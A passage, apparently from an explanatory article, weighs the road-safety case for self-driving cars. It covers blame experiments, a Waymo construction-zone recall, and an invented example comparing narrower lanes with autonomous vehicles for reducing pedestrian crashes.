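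The association had repeated the 94 percent figure on Twitter, but Adkins's argument doesn't need it, because he relies on measured crash rates. Experiments also give his complaint some support, since people often blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same crash. But stricter scrutiny of software is partly justified, because one flaw can affect thousands of cars and the company can correct it. Correcting a flaw doesn't have to interrupt service for long. Waymo's own safety board decided on the construction-zone recall, and the company began returning its cars to freeways about five weeks after the May incidents.

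Homendy and Adkins both object to the public accepting tens of thousands of road deaths a year, but they disagree about which remedy people are neglecting. Nothing in the crash data requires choosing between the two, and Zipper agrees that governments can pursue both. The remedies work at different speeds. In the invented example of 12 speeding drivers who hit pedestrians at the edge of a town in a decade, narrower lanes cut the number to 3. If one car in ten drove itself and never sped, the number would fall only to about 11, because the human drivers would still miss the sign. But the self-driving cars would keep to the limit in every other town they passed through, including those that never rebuild their roads.
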